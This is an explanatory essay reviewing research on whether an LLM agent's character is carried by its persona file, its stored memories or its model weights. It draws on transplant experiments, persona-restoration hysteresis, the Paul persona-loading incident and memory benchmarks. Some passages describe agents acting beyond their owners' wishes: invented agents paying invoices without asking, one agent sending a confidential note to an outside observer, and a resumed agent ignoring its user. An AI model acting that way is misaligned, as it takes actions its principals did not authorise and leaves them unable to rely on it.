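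A simple model, with invented numbers, shows where this can lead. Let $a_t$ be the share of payments about which Mira asks in session $t$, $s$ the share that her persona text calls for, $d$ the share under the model's default, and $m_t$ the share in the memories she retrieves. Suppose her conduct is a weighted average of the three, and that her memories reflect what she did last time:

$$a_t = w_s s + w_d d + w_m m_t, \qquad m_{t+1} = a_t, \qquad w_s + w_d + w_m = 1$$

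If the persona text stays fixed, her conduct settles at

$$a^* = \frac{w_s s + w_d d}{w_s + w_d}$$

With $s = 1$, $d = 0.5$ and weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, she ends up asking about 80% of payments. The weight on memory has dropped out of the formula, so in this model memory affects how quickly her behaviour changes but not where it ends up.

Now suppose the persona text stops loading and the default takes over its weight. The share of payments Mira asks about falls gradually towards 50%, to about 65%, 58% and 54% over the next three sessions, because her memories still contain examples of asking. If memory had a weight of 0.9 and the other two weights kept their proportions, she would still ask about 77% of payments in the first session after the loss. Good memories can therefore hide the loss of a persona text for a while. Memories can also delay recovery. In *Layered Mutability* (2026),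 restoring an agent's original self-description did not restore its original behaviour while it kept the memories it had made under an edited one.

If Mira is instead allowed to rewrite the persona text to match her recent conduct, $s$ drifts towards $a_t$, which is always a little closer to the default than $s$ is. Only the default stays fixed, so her conduct slowly falls to 50%, even though every edit accurately described how she had been behaving.

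The model leaves out a lot, including the selectivity of memory. A persona that favours one kind of record could shift the agent's behaviour further than a plain average would. The model also omits the owner's corrections, which come from outside the loop and can reverse the trend if the harness retrieves them. Each experiment above supports one or two of the model's steps, but none follows an agent through the whole loop and measures its behaviour.

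One remedy is to let only part of the persona change. *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026) proposes a stable core identity, with the agent's action log attached, and a surface persona that may drift. It also keeps the full persona in a single place, since two copies could diverge. For Mira, the sentence about irreversible steps would belong in the core, while her tone with suppliers could evolve. In the simple model, this holds $s$ fixed, so her conduct can return to something other than the default. How closely it returns still depends on how much weight the language model gives the sentence.

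## Whether persona text, memories or training carries the character

Keeping Mira's core persona text fixed protects her character only to the extent that the text carries it. Suppose another firm runs an agent called Otto (also invented) on the same model. His persona text includes "I act first and report afterwards", and his memories record a year of promptly paid invoices and grateful replies from the owner. Someone swaps the two agents' persona files but not their memories, and then both agents receive an invoice. Does each agent now behave more like the original Mira or the original Otto?

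Both agents run on the same model, so the weights can't account for any difference between them. If the persona text carries everything that distinguishes them, Mira will now pay first and report afterwards. If the memories carry everything, she will ask as before. A transplant experiment measures where she falls between these extremes, with a ratio of the same form as Choi and colleagues' measure of inherited habits. Let $b$ be the share of payments about which an agent asks:

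$$\text{transplant index} = \frac{b_{\text{after}} - b_{\text{own}}}{b_{\text{donor}} - b_{\text{own}}}$$

An index of 0 means that the agent behaves as it did before, and 1 means that it behaves like the donor. Exchanging the memories instead of the persona texts gives a second index. The two indices needn't add up to 1, because the persona text and the memories may contain some of the same information.

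### Exchanging records between simulated agents

Alisch, Murthy and colleagues ran this kind of experiment in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*. Fifty agents, all running on Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, posted, exchanged messages and formed groups on three simulated social platforms, with no task to complete. Each had a fixed persona text from a bank of synthetic personas and a memory store that it filled itself. The researchers copied every agent's complete state at set times so they could test the copies without disturbing the simulation.

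For the transplants, the researchers ran a world with a 51st agent, whose persona text was strongly authoritarian. They paired it with each of 20 ordinary agents and combined the persona text of one with the memories of the other. A personality battery of 40 tasks gave 105 measures for each combination. They used these to calculate each combination's distance from the centre of the ordinary population, on a scale where 1 is the authoritarian agent's greatest distance from that centre.

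| Persona text | Memories | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.187 |
| Ordinary | Authoritarian | 0.604 |
| Authoritarian | Ordinary | 0.567 |
| Authoritarian | Authoritarian | 0.898 |

Alisch and colleagues summarise this as a move of about 60% of the way to the donor for either transplant. The index is slightly lower, 0.59 for memories and 0.53 for persona text, if the starting point is the ordinary agents' own average distance of 0.187 instead of zero. Memories moved the recipient farther than persona text in 15 of the 20 pairs, but the average difference was only 0.037, so neither had a much larger effect. An ordinary agent that received the authoritarian persona text and kept its own memories ended up about halfway between its old character and the donor's on this battery.

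Alisch and colleagues infer from another comparison that the choice of memories matters more than the choice of persona text. The distances varied more when they combined the authoritarian persona text with 20 different sets of ordinary memories (standard deviation 0.075) than when they combined the authoritarian memories with 20 different ordinary persona texts (0.043). However, the ordinary persona texts may simply have been more alike than the ordinary memories.

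All 20 pairs share one donor, which was about 14 standard deviations outside the ordinary population. An agent with such an extreme persona probably writes unusually distinctive memories. Mira and Otto differ much less, so the balance between their persona texts and memories could be different. Alisch and colleagues accept that some donors' personas may dominate their memories, or the reverse. The distance scale measures how unusual an agent is, not exactly how closely it resembles the donor, but the researchers' map of the results does place the mixed agents between the two originals.

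### Restarting agents in a running world

Personality tests can detect a change that has little effect on behaviour, as Han and colleagues found for agreeableness and sycophancy. Alisch and colleagues therefore also swapped two agents' memory stores and conversation histories, left each agent's persona text in place, and restarted their world.

The first exchange swapped memories and history between the authoritarian agent and an ordinary one. The authoritarian agent had already fallen silent, and it did nothing for 24 hours when restarted without an exchange. The ordinary agent took 49 actions when restarted with its own memories and history, but none with the authoritarian agent's. In all 45 turns, the text it wrote before each decision was closer to the authoritarian agent's than to its own usual text, so the change was present from the first turn. The authoritarian agent took four actions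 after receiving the ordinary agent's memories and history. However, inactivity is a poor test of character, because a model that reads a long record of doing nothing may simply continue it.

A second exchange, between two active agents called Leonard and Jacquelynn, is more informative. With Leonard's memories and history, Jacquelynn sent 1,148 messages to other agents, compared with 53 when she was restarted unchanged. Only 10% went to her own former partner, who had previously received all her messages, while 37% went to Leonard's former partners. One of those partners, Mary, stopped writing to Leonard and began writing to Jacquelynn.

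The researchers also exchanged persona texts between these two agents. The table gives average transplant indices for all restarted agents. A negative value means the agent moved away from the donor.

| What the researchers measured | Memories and history exchanged (4 agents) | Persona text exchanged (2 agents) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actions | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Amount of reading | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Choice between private messages and public posts | 0.93 | 0.13 |
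| Wording of reasoning before an action | 0.59 | −0.9 |
| Expressed personality traits | 0.53 | −0.05 |

Persona text changed how active the agents were, but the other measures mostly followed the memories and history. This is a little surprising because persona text clearly mattered in the original runs, where an agent's personality scores at the first checkpoint predicted its average expression of 199 out of 241 traits over the rest of the run. Persona text may have much of its effect early, through the history the agent builds up while following it. That history would then limit the effect of a persona text introduced later.

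These averages come from only six restarts involving two pairs of agents, and one agent overshot its donor's rate of messages almost fivefold. The restarts also moved the memory store and the conversation history together, so the effect can't be credited to stored memories alone. Conversation history can keep traces of a persona in the context for a while even after the persona text has gone, as it did for the agent in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*

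### Self-description inside memories

Persona text and memories are also hard to compare because the agents wrote their memories under the influence of their persona texts. An authoritarian persona affects which events an agent records and how it describes them. A note such as "They ignored the rules again, so I put them in their place" (invented) records an event but also shows much of the agent's character. Transplanting the memories therefore carries over some self-description.

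An experimenter could separate the effect of the events in the donor's notes from that of the donor's voice by having a neutral model rewrite the notes as a plain account of who did what. If the index for memories stayed near 0.6, the events would account for most of the memories' effect, and if it fell sharply, the voice would. Alisch and colleagues acknowledge that persona and memory are coupled in this way, but didn't run such a test.

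Developers disagree about where to put the character. *MemoryForge* (2026) puts it in a lifetime of autobiographical memories, all generated from a brief persona description. The harness retrieves the memories that suit the situation instead of using a fixed description. *SemaClaw* stores persona text apart from accumulated memory, because its designers expect an agent that mixes the two to change unpredictably as its memory grows. Separate storage protects the persona file from careless edits, but it may not protect the agent's behaviour. Alisch and colleagues also kept a fixed persona text apart from the memories, and the memories still moved their agents more than halfway to the donor.

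*Self-Knowledge of an Amnesic Patient* (Klein, Loftus and Kihlstrom, 1996) describes W.J., an 18-year-old student who temporarily lost her memory of recent events but still knew her own traits. Five days after hitting her head in a fall, she couldn't recall a single personal event from the past six or seven months, which included her first term at college. She rated how well 80 adjectives described her since she had started there, and her ratings were consistent with those she gave four weeks later, when her memory had returned. *Preserved Self-Evaluation in Amnesia Supports Access to the Self through Introspective Computation* (Juskenaite, Quinette and colleagues, 2016) reports that her ratings for college correlated only weakly with her ratings for high school, so she wasn't just describing her younger self.

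Mira could likewise lose her log of invoices and still say she asks first, as long as the harness loads her persona text. But W.J.'s months at college had changed her brain, which went on producing her behaviour. Mira's work doesn't change her model's weights, so if her persona text and memories both disappear, only the default character remains. W.J.'s ratings are also self-reports, which can be stable without being accurate. In *Who Are You?*, seven patients with severe amnesia gave stable accounts of their personalities over a year, but their caregivers described them differently.

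### Restoring the persona text and keeping the memories

Owners are more likely to edit a persona file than to swap it with another agent's. If an edit turns out badly, the obvious fix is to restore the old version. In *Layered Mutability*, Krti Tallam tested whether restoring the file also restores the old behaviour.

The original persona text described a "careful, thorough, and uncertainty-aware" agent, while the edited text described a concise, decisive one that was inclined to act. GPT-4.1 mini answered five work problems, and the larger GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 1 to 7. One problem, which was close to Mira's job, involved an odd-looking payment request for an amount too small to trigger a manual check.

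Tallam built up memories under the edited text by sending the agent five user messages asking for fast, confident advice with few caveats. The agent's software decided whether to store each exchange. Tallam then restored the original persona text but kept these memories. In the table, the trait score measures how concise and decisive the answers were, and the last column measures how well they matched the persona text in force at the time.

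| Persona text | Memories | Trait | Preference for action | Thoroughness | Match with persona text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 2.0 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited | None | 7.0 | 6.0 | 4.4 | 7.0 |
| Edited | Kept | 7.0 | 6.4 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Original, restored | Kept | 5.4 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

Tallam expresses the result as a hysteresis ratio. Hysteresis is the tendency of a system to retain an effect after its cause has gone, like iron that stays magnetised after someone removes the magnet. The ratio compares the change that remained after the restoration with the full change before it:

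$$H = \frac{\text{restored} - \text{control}}{\text{edited with memory} - \text{control}} = \frac{5.4 - 2.0}{7.0 - 2.0} = 0.68$$

About two thirds (0.68) of the change in the trait score survived. The ratio depends a lot on the score used. It is 0.65 for preference for action but 0.94 for thoroughness, which hardly recovered. The 0.68 may also be too high, because the edited text alone had already pushed the trait score to the top of the scale, so any additional effect of the memories couldn't show up in the denominator.

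Five problems and one model family are a small basis for a general claim, and the scores are a judge model's subjective ratings. The judge also saw the active persona text with each answer, which could have influenced its other scores. A more serious problem is that all five messages in the memories expressed a user's wish for speed. An agent that reads "for this team, speed and momentum matter more than completeness" has a good reason to give short, decisive answers, whatever its persona text used to be. The remaining change could come entirely from the agent following its user's preferences, without any lasting picture of itself as decisive.

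To settle this, the experiment would have needed a control agent that kept the original persona text throughout and stored memories of the same user preferences. If that agent also scored 5.4, the temporary edit would have had no lasting effect of its own. If it scored 3.0, the preferences would account for 1.0 of the 3.4-point difference, and the edited persona's effect on the memories would have to account for the other 2.4, for instance through which exchanges the agent stored and how it had replied in them.

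A follow-up pilot in Tallam's paper comes close to being a control of this kind. It tested GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on ten security problems and measured how much each answer differed in meaning from the control answer, without using a judge model. The memories were 50 short technical questions and answers that Tallam had written in advance, and they expressed no preference for speed. After the restoration, the average hysteresis ratios were 0.78 and 0.80.

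Those ratios can't reflect a persona that persisted, because the agent hadn't written the 50 items and nothing in them depended on the edited text. After the restoration, the model read the original persona text and the 50 items, just as it would have if Tallam had never edited the persona. Yet GPT-4o mini's answers averaged 575 characters, compared with 1,580 in the control. Short answers in the context were apparently enough to make the model write short answers. Tallam acknowledges that the pilot can't distinguish lasting effects of the edit from general sensitivity to added context, and has planned a larger study with further controls.

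These objections don't change the practical lesson for Mira's owner. Suppose an employee rewrites Mira's persona text to favour speed, and the owner restores it a month later. Mira's notes from that month may still lead her to pay without asking. The owner will want to know about that risk whether the notes preserve a self-image or just somebody's instructions, though the distinction matters for the theory and for deciding which notes to delete.

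### Persona text, model and rules in a field study

Wilson and colleagues' field study on Moltbook is unusual because it varied the persona text (SOUL.md), the model and the operating rules (AGENTS.md) on the same live site. One of the thirteen agents had OpenClaw's default configuration and ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Four others differed from it in persona text, four in model and four in operating rules. Each agent ran about 400 sessions in a week. The table shows the lowest and highest averages in each group.

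| Measure | Default agent | Four persona files | Four other models | Four sets of rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per contribution | 92 | 9–261 | 96–216 | 66–93 |
| Phrases of disagreement per 100 sentences | 11 | 3–33 | 14–20 | 5–7 |
| Questions per 100 sentences | 8 | 0–23 | 0–3 | 5–19 |
| Communities in which the agent took part | 8 | 4–9 | 1–6 | 4–11 |

Wilson and colleagues show that a persona file can affect style more than a change of model does, but not that it usually does. Persona files produced the widest range on the first three measures, and the researchers call persona text the dominant influence on behaviour. However, the width of that range depends on how much the chosen files differed. Oracle's file, for example, included the rule "Never ask questions", and Oracle asked none. If the researchers had written four mild variations on the default persona, changing the model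 would probably have produced the wider range.

Different instructions also complicate the comparison between the default agent and the four other models. The scheduled message that woke the default agent told it to act according to its SOUL.md personality, while the message for the others told them only to engage with the platform. Each configuration had only one agent, and the researchers reported no significance tests, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

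The rule sets included a rough test of memory. Two of the four agents kept their memory files, while the other two had theirs wiped and were told to treat every session as a fresh start. Of the two agents with cautious rules, the one without memory took part in 11 communities and the one with memory in 4. Of the two with permissive rules, the one without memory took part in 5 and the one with memory in 8. These results don't show a general effect of losing memory. OpenClaw also kept a continuous session for each agent between scheduled runs, so the agents "without memory" may still have had earlier conversation in their context.

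This doesn't contradict the transplant results, because Wilson and colleagues never gave an agent another agent's memories, and they mainly measured style, which their persona files addressed directly. Their appendix shows how hard it is to trace a habit to one record. OpenClaw's default SOUL.md includes an instruction to ask before acting externally when in doubt, and the default AGENTS.md repeats it for emails and public posts. An owner who deleted one file might see no change because the other still contained the instruction.

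### What training contributes

Training comes before persona text and memories. A model first learns to predict many kinds of writer, and developers then train it to behave as they want an assistant to behave. This second stage makes one character, the consultant-like default that Lu and colleagues located, much more probable than the others. Persona text has to shift the model from that default by making a different character more probable.

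Training therefore affects the result twice, by setting the default and by determining how strongly the model responds to a description of itself. In a simple version of the formula from Bigelow and colleagues, the log odds that an agent asks before paying are

$$\log o = b + k$$

where $b$ is the model's default and $k$ is the amount that Mira's persona text adds in that model. The table uses invented values.

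| Model | $b$ | $k$ | Asks without the text | Asks with the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided and responsive | 0 | 3 | 50% | 95% |
| Reckless and unresponsive | −3 | 1 | 5% | 12% |
| Cautious and responsive | 3 | 3 | 95% | nearly 100% |

The same file raises the rate by 45 percentage points in the first model, 7 in the second and less than 5 in the third. The second model's training has left the persona text too weak to produce the described behaviour. The third model already behaves mostly as described without the file, so an owner who tested Mira only on that model might conclude that the file was useless.

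Simulations by Alisch and colleagues illustrate the model's influence. They gave agents the same bank of persona texts on four different models and counted how many other agents each one stayed in contact with for at least seven consecutive hours. Out of a possible 49, the average was 2.6 on Llama 4 Scout, 3.2 on Qwen, 23 on GLM-4.5-Air and 39 on Gemini 3.8 Flash. When they kept Qwen and changed the bank of persona texts, the averages ranged only from about 5 to 13. GLM and Gemini each ran in a single world, but the gap is very large. An owner who moved a reserved agent from Qwen to Gemini with all its files might find it much more sociable.

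Developers deliberately train in some of these limits, especially those on harmful conduct. Tallam suggests that this training usually outweighs a simple edit to an agent's self-description, but Lu and colleagues' role prompts overcame it in most cases. Training makes some behaviour harder to produce through persona text but does not necessarily prevent it.

Further training can also put a self-description into the weights, as Hao and Ho did with their five definitions of identity. Mira's owner rents a model that many other customers use, so its weights contain nothing specific to Mira.

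The three carriers also differ in how easily the owner can inspect them. As Tallam notes, a person can compare two versions of a persona text line by line, and can read an agent's memories but not tell how much each one will affect its decisions. The effect of the weights is visible only in behaviour. After restoring an edited SOUL.md, Mira's owner can confirm in seconds that the sentence about irreversible steps is back, but has to give her an invoice to find out whether she has started asking again.

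## What an agent did when its persona text stopped being loaded

Comparing two versions of a persona file doesn't show whether the harness is sending the file to the model. In February 2026, a personal agent called Paul began to speak of Paul as someone else, although nobody had edited or deleted its persona text.

Paul ran on Claude Opus 4.5 inside a customised version of OpenClaw, and its user talked to it on Discord. Between conversations, Paul received "heartbeats", scheduled messages that prompted it to check whether anything needed doing. After a series of heartbeats, the user sent an ordinary greeting. The agent referred to Paul in the third person and said it couldn't reach the user on Discord, even though the user was reading its reply there. When the user wrote "I'm reading you on Discord, mate", the agent went back to talking as Paul.

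David Fraile Navarro investigated the incident in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* His first explanation was that the repeated automated exchanges had gradually displaced the persona. To test this, he rebuilt the conversation with the same model version, heartbeat message and Discord formatting. He let the model generate its own replies to the heartbeats, and also replayed the original conversation word for word. He kept the persona text in the system prompt throughout, and the agent never failed in 46 attempts.

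That rules out a strong effect of repetition, but not a weak one. If heartbeats caused a failure 6% of the time, there would still be about a 1 in 17 chance of seeing no failures in 46 attempts.

### Persona text on the first turn only

The fault was in how two programs worked together. OpenClaw's gateway, which carries messages between the chat service and the model, passed each message to Claude Code, a program from Anthropic. Claude Code has its own system prompt, to which the gateway added a block of text containing Paul's persona, the heartbeat instructions and information about the Discord channel.

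The gateway added this block to the command that started a session, but not to the commands that resumed it. Claude Code didn't save the block between commands. From the second turn onwards, the model therefore received the whole conversation so far and Claude Code's own system prompt, but none of the Paul persona text.

Fraile Navarro confirmed this by recording what the software sent to the model in a two-turn session. The system prompt shrank by 38%, from 44,654 characters on the first turn to 27,478 on the second. The 21 messages of conversation history were still there.

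Paul's setup was customised, but the same behaviour was an OpenClaw default. OpenClaw's *CLI Backends* listed "first" as the default setting for when to send the system prompt to Claude Code. It recommended using Claude Code as a fallback when the usual model provider was down. With those defaults, an agent could have lost its persona during an outage, because only the first message sent through the fallback would have included the persona text.

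Three months after the incident, someone else independently reported that resumed sessions behaved as "generic Claude". OpenClaw now sends the persona text on every turn by default and keeps the old behaviour as a legacy mode.

According to Anthropic's *CLI reference*, recent versions of Claude Code record the system prompt on a conversation's first request and reuse it unless the user switches this off. This should protect an agent like Paul, but if Mira's owner corrects her persona text, a conversation already under way may continue with the old version. Some other settings still don't survive a restart, so Anthropic advises users to supply several launch options again when they resume a session, including the choice of backup model.

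### Sessions with and without the text

The fault let Fraile Navarro remove the persona text while leaving the conversation in place. In his main experiment, the harness sent the persona text either on every turn or only on the first. The agent then received 1, 3, 7 or 15 heartbeats, followed by the greeting from the original incident.

He checked the reply for three signs of failure: the agent including the acknowledgement code meant for heartbeats, not recognising that it was talking to the user on Discord, or treating Paul as someone else.

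| Block sent | Heartbeats | Acknowledgement code | Discord not recognised | Paul treated as someone else | Any failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every turn | 1 to 15 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| First turn only | 1 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| First turn only | 3 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| First turn only | 7 | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
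| First turn only | 15 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

In total, 37 of 40 sessions failed without the block, and none of 20 failed with it. A single heartbeat was enough to produce the failure, and further heartbeats changed how the agent failed more than how often. After one heartbeat, half the replies contained only the acknowledgement code, but after fifteen none did, and the agent instead tended to explain that the message was for Paul.

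Two of the three signs are weak evidence about the persona, because the missing block also contained the heartbeat instructions and the channel information. An agent without those instructions could easily misuse the code regardless of its persona. The clearest evidence about the persona is that the agent treated Paul as someone else in 31 of the 40 sessions.

Restoring the block reversed the effect. When the harness sent it again with the greeting, the agent answered as Paul in 10 of 10 sessions. It did so in another 10 of 10 when Fraile Navarro left out the line naming Discord as the channel. In five other conversations, he supplied the block, withheld it and supplied it again, and each time the agent went from speaking about Paul to speaking as Paul. This is strong evidence that the block made the difference. But he doesn't report restoring the persona text alone, so some of the effect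 may have come from the other instructions.

This agent recovered quickly, whereas in Tallam's experiment about two thirds of the change in the agent's answers remained after the original persona text was restored. This may be because the two experiments measured different things. Persona text states the agent's name, so the agent can give its name again as soon as the text is restored. Tallam measured the style of the agent's answers, which a model can keep copying from examples in its memories.

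### Conversation as a temporary support

The agent sometimes kept speaking as Paul after losing the block. In a follow-up, Fraile Navarro replaced the heartbeats with a conversation in which a person brought out the Paul persona, then resumed the session without the block. The agent treated Paul as someone else in none of 20 sessions, compared with 8 of 10 after a single heartbeat.

This may explain how a fault that affected every resumed turn could go unnoticed for a while. Replies in Paul's voice are examples of Paul speaking, and Bigelow and colleagues found that models treat such examples much like evidence about the speaker. As long as the user kept chatting with Paul, the conversation could partly make up for the missing text. The first explanation was therefore partly right, since automated exchanges did matter, but only once the persona text was gone.

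Fraile Navarro acknowledges that the follow-up both replaced an automatic message with a person and added much more about Paul to the exchange. A scheduled message full of references to Paul's character might have worked just as well as a person. It is also possible that a person asking for a brief status report would have worked as badly as a heartbeat. If so, a day of errands like "Please deal with the Harlow invoice", which contains nothing about who Mira is, might support her persona little better than a series of heartbeats would.

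### Normal conversation under another name

In the original incident, one correction from the user seemed to fix the problem. In the experiments, the same correction restored normal conversation in only 13 of 37 failed sessions. More often, the agent took the correction as another message between the user and Paul, and in one reply it dismissed the correction as "not for me".

Even a normal conversation was poor evidence that Paul was back. The greeting in the main experiment addressed Paul by name, which exposed the change. When Fraile Navarro removed the name, none of ten agents without the block treated Paul as someone else, and they seemed to be working normally. He then asked them, "who am I talking to right now?" All ten identified themselves as Claude. An owner who rarely addresses an agent by name could therefore miss the change.

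He put the same question to agents that had apparently recovered after the user's correction. Their replies were hard to classify because many mentioned both Paul and Claude. Under scoring rules he had fixed in advance, none of the 18 recovered agents identified as Paul, compared with 15 of 17 agents that had received the block on every turn. But when three models coded the replies independently, their counts for the second group ranged from 6 to all 17.

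Fraile Navarro therefore wrote a new rule based on which name the agent used for itself. An agent counted as Paul if it called itself Paul, even if it mentioned Opus 4.5 as the underlying model, and as Claude if it called itself Claude, even if it mentioned Paul as the bot's name. Under this rule, 1 of 18 recovered agents counted as Paul, compared with 17 of 17 controls, and all three coders agreed on every reply. He devised the rule after seeing the disagreement, so it deserves less weight than the original, but the gap between the groups is very large under both.

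Every control reply mentioned the underlying model as well as Paul, so a simpler rule that accepted only a plain "I'm Paul" would have scored both groups at zero and hidden the difference between them.

These results also leave some doubt about the 20 sessions in which conversation seemed to preserve the persona. The reported measure for those sessions was whether the agent visibly treated Paul as someone else, and an agent that doesn't do this can still call itself Claude when asked.

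### The identity that says "I"

Fraile Navarro describes these results by distinguishing represented from enacted identity. An identity is represented if the context contains information about it, and enacted if the agent speaks as that identity when it says "I". Without the block, Paul was still represented because the conversation history mentioned him often. The agent could name Paul and recognise that a message was meant for him, but it didn't speak as him.

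This is narrower than enactment in Mira's case, which includes asking before she pays. Paul's test covered only who was speaking, which the agent revealed by how it referred to Paul or how it answered a direct question.

The distinction still matters for an agent that stores its character in several places. Suppose Mira's persona text stops loading, but a search retrieves the note "Paid the Harlow invoice without asking. The owner corrected me." A model speaking as Mira can read "me" as itself, but a model speaking as Claude might read the note as another agent's record. It could still work out that the owner wants to be asked, but it would no longer learn much about its own character from the note. Nobody has tested this with retrieved notes. If the problem is real, adding the agent's name and a line such as "this is your own record" to each note would be a simple precaution.

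The source of the name Claude is less clear. Fraile Navarro suggests that the agent returned to the model's trained default, the character near one end of the Assistant Axis that Lu and colleagues identified. But the sessions without the block still had Claude Code's own system prompt, and he also calls Claude the identity of the harness. Because the model and the harness shared a name, it is impossible to tell from the replies whether the name came from training or the remaining prompt. Zhao and Zhao found that changing the description of an agent's software could change what the agent called itself, so the prompt could well be the source. Running Paul on another developer's model inside the same harness would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

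### Decisions that the experiments left out

The outcomes measured were the stray acknowledgement code, the failure to recognise Discord and the agent's references to itself. They show that removing the block changed whom the agent claimed to be, but not whether it would have handled money, advice or a private file differently, because none of the experiments measured a decision in a task.

It would be risky to infer an agent's habits from the name it uses for itself. The agents that called themselves Claude might have kept some of Paul's habits, especially with examples of those habits still in the conversation. Lu and colleagues' models similarly did a debugger's work under their own names.

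The closest thing to a practical consequence was that the user might get no answer. At the time, the delivery software removed the acknowledgement code from the beginning and end of each reply, and discarded the reply if nothing was left. It would have discarded 9 of the 37 failed replies. The other 28 would have reached the user, but 19 of them without the code, which was the clearest technical sign of the fault. Silently ignoring the user is a real problem, but the missing heartbeat instructions may be as much to blame as the missing persona.

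The work is careful within its limits. Fraile Navarro specified the sample sizes, predictions and scoring rules before running each batch, and he kept the predictions that failed. In the main experiment, a blind human coder agreed closely with the judge model, with a kappa of 0.93 for recognising Discord and 0.80 for identity, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. But he used only one version of one model, one agent's files and one combination of programs. He also ran the heartbeats in quick succession, so the results don't cover an agent that receives them over several days.

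A separate experiment in Jihoon Jeong's *M-CARE* did measure decisions with and without a few words of character-like instruction. Two copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or defect in a version of the prisoner's dilemma. In ten matches, one copy had instructions to be aggressive and decisive, and the other had instructions to be careful and never lose. In ten other matches, neither copy had any such instructions. Although neither instruction mentioned defecting, the copies cooperated about 20% of the time with the instructions and about 95% without them.

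That is a large change in behaviour, yet the same model's results hardly changed with its persona in another of Jeong's simulations. Jeong explains the difference by proposing that persona text has more influence when an agent has few options. If so, Mira's text would most affect choices like the one between asking and paying.

This pattern is less well supported than the result for the single game. Jeong ranks five games by the influence of the instructions, with scores of 0.58 for Avalon, 0.35 for Codenames and 0.10 for chess. Before rescaling, the measured shifts in those three games were almost the same (0.22, 0.22 and 0.24), so the order depends on the rescaling. Jeong's instructions were also present or absent for a whole match, whereas Paul's disappeared partway through a conversation that could partly substitute for them.

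### An identity that was said to survive resets

Paul had lost the identity despite keeping the conversation, but another of the 20 cases in *M-CARE* seems to show the opposite. Hazel_OC, an autonomous agent on Moltbook, kept its account of its own identity after a context reset that apparently erased the conversation. Jeong suggests that the identity was in the model's "generation patterns", which come from its weights, and not in stored memory.

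The evidence for this is thin. It comes from Hazel_OC's self-reports over roughly 30 days. Jeong places the case at the lowest of his four levels of evidence, which can suggest a hypothesis but not confirm one. He also notes that it is unclear how much a person helped design the agent's self-observations, and that the case needs repeating with other agents.

The two cases may not conflict, because a context reset clears the conversation, while Paul's fault stopped the persona text from loading. If the harness loads the persona text again after a reset, the agent is in much the same position as Paul was when the text came back, and Paul's identity returned in every such session.

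Hazel_OC may have had persona text to reload. In another case report, Jeong says that the agent's "Hard Shell", his term for its instructions and persona description, changed in response to the karma it received from others on the site. Text that an agent can revise has to be stored outside the conversation. Harnesses commonly load such text automatically, and according to OpenClaw's *Workspace bootstrap files*, OpenClaw does so even when it runs an agent through OpenAI's Codex. If Hazel_OC's harness did something similar, the agent's context contained a description of Hazel_OC from the first turn after each reset. That description might even have included the claim that its identity survives resets.

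The default character could explain the rest, since a model asked about its identity several times will probably give similar answers. But it is a poor explanation for details such as Hazel_OC's name or its history with its owner. The more distinctive the surviving account was, the more likely it came from a file.

An owner could distinguish between these explanations by adding an invented detail that no model could guess to the agent's persona text, then removing every stored record, resetting the context and asking the agent to describe itself. The owner would ask the same of a new session of the same model that had never had the records. If the two descriptions were equally close to the agent's original account, the model's default character would be enough to explain what survived. If the invented detail reappeared, the harness would still be supplying the text.

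## How to measure whether a loss changes behaviour

An invented detail in Mira's persona text can show whether the text reaches the model, but not whether she would handle a payment differently without it. To find that out, an experimenter has to give her the same tasks repeatedly, both with and without the text. The repeats are needed because the software draws tokens at random, so the same agent may ask about the Harlow invoice in one run and pay it in the next.

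The effect of a record $r$ is the difference between the agent's behaviour with and without it, averaged over a fixed set of tasks $T$:

$$\Delta_r = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\big[\,p(\text{ask} \mid r, t) - p(\text{ask} \mid \text{no } r, t)\,\big]$$

These probabilities can't be observed directly, so the experimenter estimates them from repeated runs. A difference between the two estimates is evidence of an effect only if it is larger than the differences between batches of runs when the agent hasn't changed. Suppose Mira asks first in 80% of runs. If nothing changes, the number of runs in which she asks first will still differ by two or more between two batches of ten about 39% of the time. An owner who deletes a record and then sees her ask first in six runs instead of eight therefore has very little evidence that the deletion changed her behaviour.

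The effect also depends on the tasks. Mira's sentence about irreversible steps might matter a lot for payments and not at all for scheduling, so an average over a normal week of work could hide most of its effect.

### An experiment with records switched on and off

*PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used this design to test whether agents work better when they can use what they saved earlier. It has 204 synthetic episodes in 26 families. Early episodes in a family give the agent something worth saving, such as a preference, a procedure or a corrected date, though in some families the record is already in place. Later episodes start in a fresh session and test whether the agent uses the record. Each later episode runs once with access to the saved records and once without, with the same prompt, tools, grader and random seed.

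In one family of tests, the agent learns that outside observers may appear in meeting summaries but must not receive the source notes. It later gets a request to share a note with "the people who should receive it". In one recorded failure, the agent sent the note to all four participants, including an observer, without consulting the saved rule. A program can check whether the agent followed the rule from the list of recipients.

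The table gives average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for seven models in the Hermes harness. Some gaps differ slightly from the difference between the two scores because of rounding.

| Model | Records off | Records on | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 0.75 | +0.24 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.52 | 0.71 | +0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.50 | 0.71 | +0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.67 | +0.19 |
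| Kimi K2.6 | 0.57 | 0.73 | +0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.50 | 0.67 | +0.17 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.53 | 0.66 | +0.13 |

All seven models did better with their records, but they still scored around 0.5 without them, so a score of 0.7 would be hard to interpret without the matched runs. PAI-Bench has no such baseline for its final probes.

The benchmark also includes control episodes in which the agent has no earlier records, or has irrelevant, obsolete or misleading ones. Xue and colleagues count a gap as evidence only when it exceeds what these controls could explain.

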